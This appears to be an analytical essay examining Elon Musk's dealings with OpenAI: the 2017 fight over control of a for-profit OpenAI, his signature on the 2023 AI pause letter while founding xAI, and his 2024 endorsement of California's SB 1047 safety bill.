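In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated in July that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, would cost up to $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes from the same week, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be the right choice. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat some of the world's best players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

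The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares, be chief executive and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

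Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, and thought it made no sense to adopt a structure that would let Musk create one. Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw". He said they could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would give it no more money until they committed to stay.

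Musk and OpenAI now give very different accounts of these events. Musk's account below comes mainly from his April 2026 testimony, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) and *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026), and in Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026). OpenAI's account comes from its 2024 timeline and its court counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025).

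| | Musk's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| **For-profit company** | He could accept one that helped the nonprofit, but not one that outgrew it | He agreed that it was the next step and had a company registered for it |
| **Control** | His majority would have shrunk as new investors joined | He gave no assurance that he would ever give it up |
| **Why the talks failed** | His co-founders went back on agreed terms and wanted as many shares as possible | They would not let one person control AGI |
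| **Money** | He gave $38 million, along with his ideas and reputation | He pledged $1 billion and gave a small fraction of it |
| **Why he left** | He lost confidence in the others and in OpenAI's ability to match Google | He could not get control and expected OpenAI to fail without him |

Musk's proposal would have let him keep control of the board for as long as he liked. He would have appointed four of the seven directors, and nobody could have joined the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have preserved his majority. If they had let the board grow, his control could have ended quickly. One extra director would have reduced his share of the seats to half, and the board of 16 that he thought likely would have reduced it to a quarter.

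A written limit on Musk's control would have removed the problem, and his co-founders had asked for one. In late August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI after the first two or three years. Musk called her list of their concerns "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control and, when asked what would happen to that control when he died, said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman is Musk's opponent in court, but the emails support the main point that Musk asked his partners to trust him to give up control and did not offer them a way to make him do it.

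OpenAI's account also leaves out some facts. A table of shareholdings that Musk's wealth manager attributed to Sutskever and Brockman gave Musk 51.2% and each of the other three founders about 11%, so Sutskever and Brockman were willing for a time to let him have a majority. In their letter of 20 September, they admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from challenging him over control. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

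In April 2016 Musk wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Seventeen months later he wanted to control OpenAI himself, at least initially. He may have thought this was the safest arrangement, because he trusted himself more than Google or his partners. But according to OpenAI, he also said on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If so, he had a reason to want the shares that was unrelated to AI safety.

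### Tesla and "certain failure"

Tesla competed with OpenAI for staff while Musk co-chaired OpenAI. In June 2017 he hired the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy to lead Tesla's computer vision work. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", he wrote, "but it had to be done". In October he told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to recruit from OpenAI too. When questioned about this at the trial, he said people should be able to work where they want.

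On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Forty-two minutes later, Musk wrote to OpenAI's other leaders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

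That night Karpathy suggested in an email that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build self-driving cars, and the profits would pay for AI research on Google's scale. OpenAI's counterclaims use the "cash cow" phrase to describe Musk's proposal without mentioning that Karpathy wrote it, but Musk did adopt the idea. He forwarded the email, called Karpathy "exactly right" and said that only Tesla could hope to rival Google, though even then the odds were small. By OpenAI's account, he offered an initial budget of $1 billion.

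The merger would have strengthened a counterweight to Google and given Tesla a team that could improve its main product. OpenAI's leaders turned it down because their staff did not want to work at Tesla and because they did not want a company Musk controlled to develop AGI. Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to earn money for its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

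Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The conflict was real but was not his only reason for leaving. Around the same time, he told Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI, while Tesla tried to recruit three or four of its people. He added that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force" if he focused on Tesla.

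In the same exchange, Zilis urged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she called the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way" and offered to talk by phone. He therefore knew of the idea of slowing a particular rival for humanity's sake five years before the pause letter, though the suggestion was Zilis's and the target was Google's lab, not OpenAI.

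In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". In November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he was now trying to build a counterweight to Google through Tesla because OpenAI could not find the resources. In December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at "0%. Not 1%", unless its resources and execution changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year.

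Musk was right that OpenAI would need more money. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. OpenAI told Musk about the new structure in advance and says he raised no objection. He turned down shares and asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. He stopped paying the rent on OpenAI's offices in 2020.

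His public criticism intensified after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model. In September 2020 he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In October 2022 he complained to Altman about a reported valuation of $20 billion, reminded him that Musk himself had provided most of the early money, and called the change "a bait and switch". He testified that he had first lost confidence in his former partners and by late 2022 believed they were trying to "steal the charity". These complaints were about ownership, openness and broken promises, and he did not ask OpenAI to slow its research in any of them.

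From 2014 to 2018, the company that alarmed Musk was Google, which he saw as the leader in AI. OpenAI became his main target only after it had succeeded without him. Neither his quarrel with OpenAI nor xAI's commercial interests can explain warnings he gave before either company existed. But more than five years before he founded xAI, he already wanted to control the project that might overtake Google, so his fear of AI was never entirely separate from his ambition to lead its development.

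## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Musk complained to Altman about a "bait and switch". Other companies hurried to release their own chatbots. Four years earlier, Musk had said OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant, and now he had no chatbot to compete with it. By the end of March 2023, he had registered a company that would compete with OpenAI and had signed a letter asking all the leading labs, including OpenAI, to pause.

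### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. Signing the letter was not a binding commitment, but the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange a pause quickly.

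During the halt, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. FLI wanted systems built under these rules to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard for a technology that its own makers did not understand. FLI did not ask anyone to withdraw a product, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 and making it more accurate and reliable.

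FLI also wanted measures that would outlast the pause, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. These would have applied to a newcomer like Musk's company once it had AI systems to regulate, so he was asking for limits on himself as well as on others.

FLI justified the pause partly by quoting OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of their training compute. FLI wrote that this point had arrived.

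The proposal's main weakness was its unclear threshold. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had neither defined a model's "power" nor explained how anyone would verify a halt. Two days later, FLI gave a partial answer in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It said that training compute was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of compute. But the same page described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", and a larger model is not always more powerful. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so other labs could only guess where the threshold was.

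### Who the threshold bound

FLI said its call concerned "a very small pool of actors". OpenAI was plainly one of them, because it had already trained GPT-4, and any larger successor would cross the letter's threshold. Google had the researchers and chips to reach that threshold. Musk's company had no model, so it could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level.

The words "at least" left open how long the pause would last. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Grok-2, which xAI released in August 2024, took about 40% more compute to train than GPT-4. If governments had set a lasting limit at GPT-4's compute, it would eventually have stopped xAI too, but only after well over a year.

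A six-month halt may have hurt OpenAI less than the threshold suggests. In mid-April 2023 Altman said publicly that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If that was true, the pause would mostly have forbidden something OpenAI was not yet doing. It would still have removed the option of starting early if a competitor drew close, which has some value to a company in the lead.

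### The order of events

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The technology publication The Information reports that Musk is recruiting researchers for a rival to ChatGPT |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date printed on FLI's letter |
| 29 March | News outlets report the letter, with Musk among more than 1,100 signatories |
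| Mid-April | The press reports a large purchase of processors, Musk's plan for a start-up to rival OpenAI, and the Nevada filing |
| 17 April | Musk says in a Fox News interview that he will build a chatbot called "TruthGPT" |
| 16 June | Musk says in Paris that he never expected a pause |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| 1 November | Musk calls for a "referee" at the British government's AI summit |
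| 4 November | xAI unveils Grok |

Some reports of the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI wrongly place the letter before xAI's incorporation. In The Verge's running log of the hearings, for example, Lopatto and Robertson (2026) wrote that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company. The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) had already given the correct incorporation date, 9 March, from a copy of the Nevada filing.

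The letter's contents also show that Musk did not sign it before founding xAI. It asks for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released five days after the filing, and a footnote cites a news story about Altman from 16 March. Musk must therefore have signed between seven and twenty days after he founded the company. He may well have signed near the end of that period. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* dates the signature of Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whom FLI had consulted on the text, to 29 March.

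The order of events rules out two explanations for why Musk founded xAI. The one more favorable to him is that he decided to compete only after asking for a pause and seeing that nobody would stop. The less favorable one is that the release of GPT-4 provoked him into founding a rival.

According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, the filing listed Musk as sole director and authorised 100 million shares. The secretary was Jared Birchall, the wealth manager who had registered a company for Musk's proposed for-profit version of OpenAI in 2017. Musk did not announce any of this. FLI's list of signatories describes him as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, so someone reading the letter on 29 March would not have learned from it that he had just founded an AI company, though The Information had already reported that he was recruiting for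 one. In April Businessworld, an Indian business magazine, pointed out that Musk had founded X.AI before he became involved in the letter, so the awkward timing was public knowledge within about three weeks.

The purchase of processors is harder to interpret. Business Insider reported in April that Musk had bought 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models, for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. According to Silicon Republic's summary of the report, a source took the purchase as a sign that Musk was "committed", since Twitter had little other reason to spend so much on GPUs.

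By a rough calculation, Musk's 10,000 GPUs seem to have been enough to attempt a training run of GPT-4's size in somewhere between two months and six and a half, depending on the chip. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training at the time, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. If Musk's chips were A100s running at 40% of that speed, they would together perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need about 195 days to reach the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. With Nvidia's newer H100 chips, the same calculation gives about 61 days. Musk did not have much else that a company needs, such as researchers, data and software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and he did not present a research team until July.

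### Musk's own explanations

Musk gave his first explanation on 16 June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", he said, but he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that Musk also repeated his call for strong regulation. Musk thought a good outcome was most likely, but warned that carelessness with AGI could end in catastrophe.

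This remark weakens the letter as evidence for any motive. If Musk expected no lab to agree, he risked nothing by signing, and he also can't have been counting on the letter to hold OpenAI back. He may, however, have adjusted his memory. By June it was obvious that the labs were carrying on, and saying he had never expected anything else spared him the embarrassment of having failed.

At xAI's launch in July, Musk said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build its own and try to do it well. He was reasoning like Schelling's hockey players, who would all accept a helmet rule but would not wear helmets alone. The position is respectable, but xAI cannot have been a response to the failure of the pause, because Musk had registered the company before FLI published the letter. His support for the letter is consistent with his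 July statement only if he had already concluded by early March that nobody would stop and then signed anyway, which is more or less what he said in Paris.

On 1 November, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Musk called for something milder than a pause, an independent "referee" who could watch the leading AI companies and raise the alarm if something looked dangerous. He said he did not know what fair rules would be, and that governments needed insight into the companies before they could oversee them. xAI unveiled Grok three days later.

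Within seven months, Musk had moved from asking for a halt to asking for an observer, and his company had produced its first model. We would expect this kind of change if rivalry explained his position. A more mundane explanation is that the pause had failed and a summit of governments was a good place to propose something they might accept. The referee also resembled the regulator he had described to the state governors in 2017, but without the power to stop anyone. At that stage, a referee would have placed very little burden on xAI, but also little on OpenAI and Google.

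On the second day of Musk's cross-examination in 2026, Altman's lawyer William Savitt asked him why he had not revealed when he signed the pause letter that he was starting an AI company. Lopatto and Robertson report that Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it.

Whether the letter was binding has no bearing on whether its readers should have known that a signatory was entering the business. Calling it non-binding was also odd for someone who had said he signed to put his view on record, because a person's record is worth less when he omits the fact most likely to change how others read it. And although the letter itself was non-binding, it called for binding action by governments if the labs refused to pause. In both this answer and the Paris remark, Musk treated the letter as a statement of opinion that he never expected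 to have practical effects.

### OpenAI's accusation

OpenAI gave the most hostile interpretation of these events in its counterclaims of April 2025. It alleges that Musk could not bear to watch ChatGPT and GPT-4 succeed after he had predicted failure, so he began a campaign to "take down OpenAI and clear the field for himself". According to OpenAI, he "quietly" created xAI and, within days, "noisily" supported the moratorium. OpenAI says the moratorium would have stalled it while everyone else, most notably Musk, caught up.

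OpenAI also describes a separate episode that bears on Musk's candour. It says that a few weeks after signing the letter, he had his personal lawyer demand confidential documents from OpenAI, supposedly to make sure, as a former donor and director, that Microsoft was not taking advantage of it. According to OpenAI, Musk never mentioned his own company. OpenAI also says that when it proposed the usual restrictions, the lawyer said it would "regret this conversation", and that Musk attacked it on national television two weeks after he got access.

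These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and some of them are overstated. OpenAI attributes the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to Musk, but FLI wrote it, about AI with human-competitive intelligence in general. OpenAI also says that Musk was building his competitor "in secret" when he asked for the documents. The television interview was in mid-May, so he must have obtained them around the start of that month. By then the Wall Street Journal had reported the Nevada filing and Musk had told a national audience that he would build a rival chatbot, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about it, even if he hadn't told them himself.

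OpenAI is right about whom the halt would have held back, but its inference that Musk wanted that result is less well supported. OpenAI also conflates two motives, both of which the letter would have served. It says that Musk "could not abide" its success, which would be a grudge, and that he wanted to "clear the field for himself", which would be ambition.

On the day the story broke, Capelouto (2023), in *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training*, discussed the signature alongside Musk's feud with Altman. The letter's wording gives some support to the idea that the two were connected, because GPT-4 is the only model named in its demand. But GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world, so it would have been hard to define a pause at the frontier by any other model.

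OpenAI, the incumbent, thought that it would lose from a pause, but other critics in 2023 worried about the opposite effect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate, because it added to the hype about their products. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer who ran a company that helps businesses use AI, called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive". Nobody ever tried the pause, so there is no way to check who was right, but OpenAI's view seems more plausible for a halt at the leader's own level.

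### Could six months have closed the gap?

FLI responded to the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up by saying that six months was "not long enough" for that. It did not discuss whether companies, including start-ups, could catch up during a pause.

xAI's later progress allows a test. A six-month pause that began on 29 March would have ended on 29 September 2023. xAI unveiled Grok five weeks after that, and by xAI's own benchmark results the first Grok model was still behind GPT-4. So the company would have come out of the pause with no product and no model at OpenAI's level. If Musk hoped to draw level during those six months, he badly misjudged how long it takes to build an AI lab.

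But a pause would have helped xAI even if it didn't catch up. It would have entered the market with a smaller gap to close, and would have had more time to recruit researchers before GPT-4 became outdated. FLI had also asked for *at least* six months, and accepted in its FAQs that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", which gave a trailing developer some reason to hope for an extension.

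The letter could also have hurt OpenAI even if no pause followed. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that civil society groups in the United States and Europe were pressing lawmakers to rein in OpenAI's research. This kind of pressure fell on the market leader rather than on a company few people had heard of. But no regulator stopped OpenAI from releasing a model as a result, and nothing suggests that Musk was involved in the complaint.

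The letter was therefore a poor way to hold back OpenAI. Musk did not expect it to work, the pause would have been too short if it had, and the letter's permanent measures would eventually have applied to him. But signing took almost no effort, and even a small chance of delaying OpenAI was reason enough to do it. His silence about X.AI is still the strongest evidence against him. If he was sincere, he had little to lose by signing as the founder of a new AI company and promising that it would respect the same limit. That promise would have been limited evidence of sincerity, because it would not have restricted him at the time, but it would at least have constrained him a little once xAI reached GPT-4's level.

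### FLI's authorship and Musk's money

Although the pause suited Musk well, FLI says he had no part in designing it. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories "did not participate in its development" and heard of it only when FLI asked them to sign. By FLI's account, then, Musk did not choose GPT-4 as the threshold or six months as the length of the pause.

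FLI had an interest in saying so, because it had taken money from Musk, most of it years before the letter. Fortune (2015) reported that $7 million of the $10 million Musk had pledged in January 2015 went out in research grants that July. Eight years later, Reuters still called the Musk Foundation "a major donor" and described the letter in its headline as a "Musk-backed campaign".

By 2023, though, FLI did not depend on Musk and had little reason to write a letter to please him. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. That is more than sixty times Musk's 2015 gift. FLI's *Finances* page says that Buterin attached no conditions and that part of the money serves as an endowment. In 2023 FLI reported income of only $624,714, of which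 a single donor gave $600,000, and covered the rest of its costs from Buterin's donation.

A simpler explanation for the overlap between FLI's views and Musk's is that he gave it money in 2015 because he agreed with it. In 2023, FLI was asking for the same thing he had asked the governors for in 2017. The gift predates both OpenAI and xAI, which makes his signature look less opportunistic. But the connection did affect the letter's reception. With Musk's name near the top, critics could dismiss a document that FLI had written and Bengio had endorsed as the project of a billionaire with a grudge.

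FLI's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, objected that those harms came from people using AI to concentrate power, reproduce oppression and pollute the supply of information, not from AI being too powerful. FLI replied that it took present harms seriously too. It also had to remove false names from the list of signatories, which pranksters had added after the letter leaked before publication.

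### The other signatories

Within two days of the letter's publication, FLI counted more than 1,500 professors and more than 1,800 chief executives among the signatories. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed. Hardly any of them had an AI lab that was trying to overtake OpenAI. Their signatures show that people could support the pause without a commercial motive, but not that Musk did.

Signatories who ran AI companies, or worked for them, make a better comparison. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, which was known for the image generator Stable Diffusion and had no language model close to GPT-4. He stood to gain from the threshold in the same way as Musk. According to Capelouto, Mostaque did not agree with everything in the letter but thought the pace of the race unsafe, given that the technology's creators saw it as a possible existential risk. "Time to take a breath,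 coordinate and carry on", he wrote. Three weeks later, Stability released a set of small language models, which the letter allowed. Connor Leahy, who ran a smaller lab called Conjecture, also signed.

So Musk was not the only trailing developer to call for a halt, which fits the catch-up theory. But the theory fits other cases poorly. Aidan Gomez ran Cohere, a $2 billion start-up that trained language models and was well behind OpenAI, so under the theory he should have welcomed a pause. He told the Financial Times that it was "not plausibly implementable" and that debating human extinction was an absurd use of time. FLI's list of prominent signatories also includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna was also a co-founder of FLI. All three supported the halt even though their employer, Google, was one of the few companies it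 might have stopped.

AI companies responded cautiously to the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's report appeared, while an Anthropic spokesman said it was helpful for people to start debating ways to make AI safer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter "a collective action problem" and thought FLI had meant to start a conversation. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring to warn about AI, but he thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead.

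Among these people, opinions about the danger and about whether a pause could work seem to be better predictors of who signed than their companies' positions. The sample is tiny and not random. Still, Gomez had a similar incentive and refused to sign, which is a reason not to assume that a trailing developer who signs is trying to catch up.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed a number of experts who had signed early about their reasons for signing, and had each of them approve the account of their views in *Why They're Worried*. According to Wired's report on the study that August, relatively few of the signatories had been worried about a looming threat to humanity. Many were more concerned about how fast OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were competing, and many did not believe that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much.

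This makes Musk's remark in Paris less damning than it sounded. Even if he signed a call for a pause that he did not expect anyone to heed, academics with nothing to sell had done the same to register their alarm. The study can't show much more than that, because Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course and relied on what the signatories chose to tell them. A signatory who had hoped to slow down a competitor would have been unlikely to say so to two students, and even less likely to approve it in writing.

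## The endorsement of SB 1047 in August 2024

In August 2024, seventeen months after signing the nonbinding pause letter, Musk endorsed SB 1047, a bill that could have legally bound his own company. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it that February. Unlike a pause, the bill would have let developers keep training models of any size if they took precautions against catastrophe. Supporting it therefore meant accepting costs and scrutiny for xAI, whereas the pause would at first have stopped only companies that were ahead of xAI.

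### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not have lowered the figure by owning its chips. The bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

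The duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision and the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. A developer was not responsible if its model had only supplied information that ordinary people could find elsewhere.

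| Stage | What the developer of a covered model had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it and publish a redacted copy |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and add safeguards |
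| After release | Send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days and every year after that, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| After a safety incident, such as theft of the model | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |
| Every year from 2026 | Hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted version of the audit |

The shutdown requirement applied to training and to every copy the developer controlled, but not to copies that others had downloaded. The bill's one outright prohibition was against a developer releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

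Developers could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state labour commissioner about a violation or a dangerous model, and could not punish them for doing so. Contractors had the same protection, as did unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

The bill was to be enforced mainly by the attorney general, who could sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to comply. From 2026 the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. These penalties applied only to violations that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

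The bill's definition of a developer did not mention headquarters, so in practice it would have applied to any developer doing business in California. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI suggested companies might leave the state, Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to businesses that offered services to Californians. Musk had pledged to leave California, but *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) pointed out that xAI would be subject to the bill anyway. A developer could have avoided the bill only by giving up its customers in California, whose economy is about the size of Germany's.

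### The timing of Musk's posts

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May. Opposition then grew quickly, and Fortune (2024) reported in July that it included companies and AI leaders who had called for regulation. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in xAI that spring, wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's global leadership.

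Wiener weakened the bill in response to criticism. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August. The August amendments removed the threat of perjury charges and dropped a planned state division for frontier models. According to Fortune (2024), amendments that Anthropic had sought also clarified that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. Fortune's account slightly overstates the change, since the final text also allowed penalties for imminent threats.

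OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on 21 August. Two days later an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce urged the state Assembly to vote no. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said no amount of clarification could fix it.

Musk endorsed the bill on X on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, he wrote that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", though he called this "a tough call" that would upset some people. He argued that governments should regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public.

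Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quotes a second post, in which Musk wrote that xAI's team was mostly in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". The endorsement is more credible than his signature on the pause letter because he pointed out his own interest, whereas he had signed the letter without mentioning that he had just founded an AI company.

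The timing of Musk's endorsement makes it harder to interpret. Wiener had finished amending the bill four days earlier, so Musk could read exactly what he was endorsing but could do little to change it. Reporters called his support unexpected, which suggests he had given little public sign of it in the six months since the bill was introduced. He posted the endorsement five days after OpenAI's letter and in the same month that he refiled his lawsuit against OpenAI.

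Musk and Wiener were unlikely allies, having clashed over a law that barred schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from the senator's office, quotes Geoffrey Hinton and several of the bill's sponsors but does not mention Musk. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the release that followed the veto, does not mention him either. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, so Wiener may not have thought Musk's name would help with a Democratic governor.

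Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, was more excited about Musk's endorsement than about any other, because opponents had portrayed the bill's backers as overprotective Democrats trying to crush progress, and nobody could plausibly describe Musk that way.

The endorsement did not noticeably soften opposition to the bill. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, came out against it the same day, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*. She wanted more time to find a solution that did not add "unnecessary bureaucracy". Wiener replied that the bill simply required companies to check their largest models for catastrophic risks. According to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*, a group of technology and business organisations urged Governor Gavin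 Newsom to veto the bill, calling it "mistargeted" even after the amendments.

### What the other developers wanted

Musk's position set him against most of the other large developers. OpenAI explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024), and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, summarised the case that Google, Meta and industry associations made against the bill. Anthropic's position is less clear. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) presents the company as a cautious supporter, but according to Fortune's report on the veto, it declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version.

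| Developer | Position | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Frontier AI affects national security and competitiveness, so the federal government should regulate it; a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California |
| Google | Opposed | The state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the way companies develop models; the bill would hamper innovation and make the United States less competitive |
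| Meta | Opposed | The same objections as Google; Meta's Yann LeCun had also said in July that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable | After the amendments the benefits "likely outweigh the costs", but some provisions were still "concerning or ambiguous" |

OpenAI reasonably argued that federal agencies know more about biological and nuclear weapons than California does. Its worry about conflicting laws was weaker, because the bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Wiener told Bloomberg that he too would have preferred a federal law, but that Congress had "a very poor record" of regulating technology (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

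Some critics had called the bill a plot by large AI companies to burden small competitors. Astral Codex Ten saw the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest, as proof that this was wrong. Their opposition is evidence that they expected to lose something under the bill, or at least not to gain. But Musk could still have supported the bill because his rivals stood to lose by it.

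OpenAI and others spent money opposing SB 1047. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on California's AI bills that year, and OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in the state capital in the spring, according to KQED. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047.

It is unclear whether xAI registered a position with the legislature or paid anyone to lobby for the bill. Business Insider, Hetzner and Government Technology all based their accounts of the endorsement on Musk's posts, and none mentioned a letter or testimony from the company. Astral Codex Ten lists xAI itself as a supporter, but the listing may rest on an assumption that the company agreed with its owner.

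### Would the bill have bound xAI?

Grok-2 fell short of the compute threshold and Grok 3 passed it easily, but a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million. The calculation below checks both conditions using Epoch AI's compute estimates. It assumes that xAI used Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their top speed and that renting one cost $2 an hour, a fairly low price for 2024.

| | SB 1047's threshold | Grok-2 | Grok 3 |
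|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | More than 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours needed | None | 21 million | 246 million |
| Cost at market prices | More than $100 million | About $42 million | About $490 million |
| Covered? | | No | Yes |

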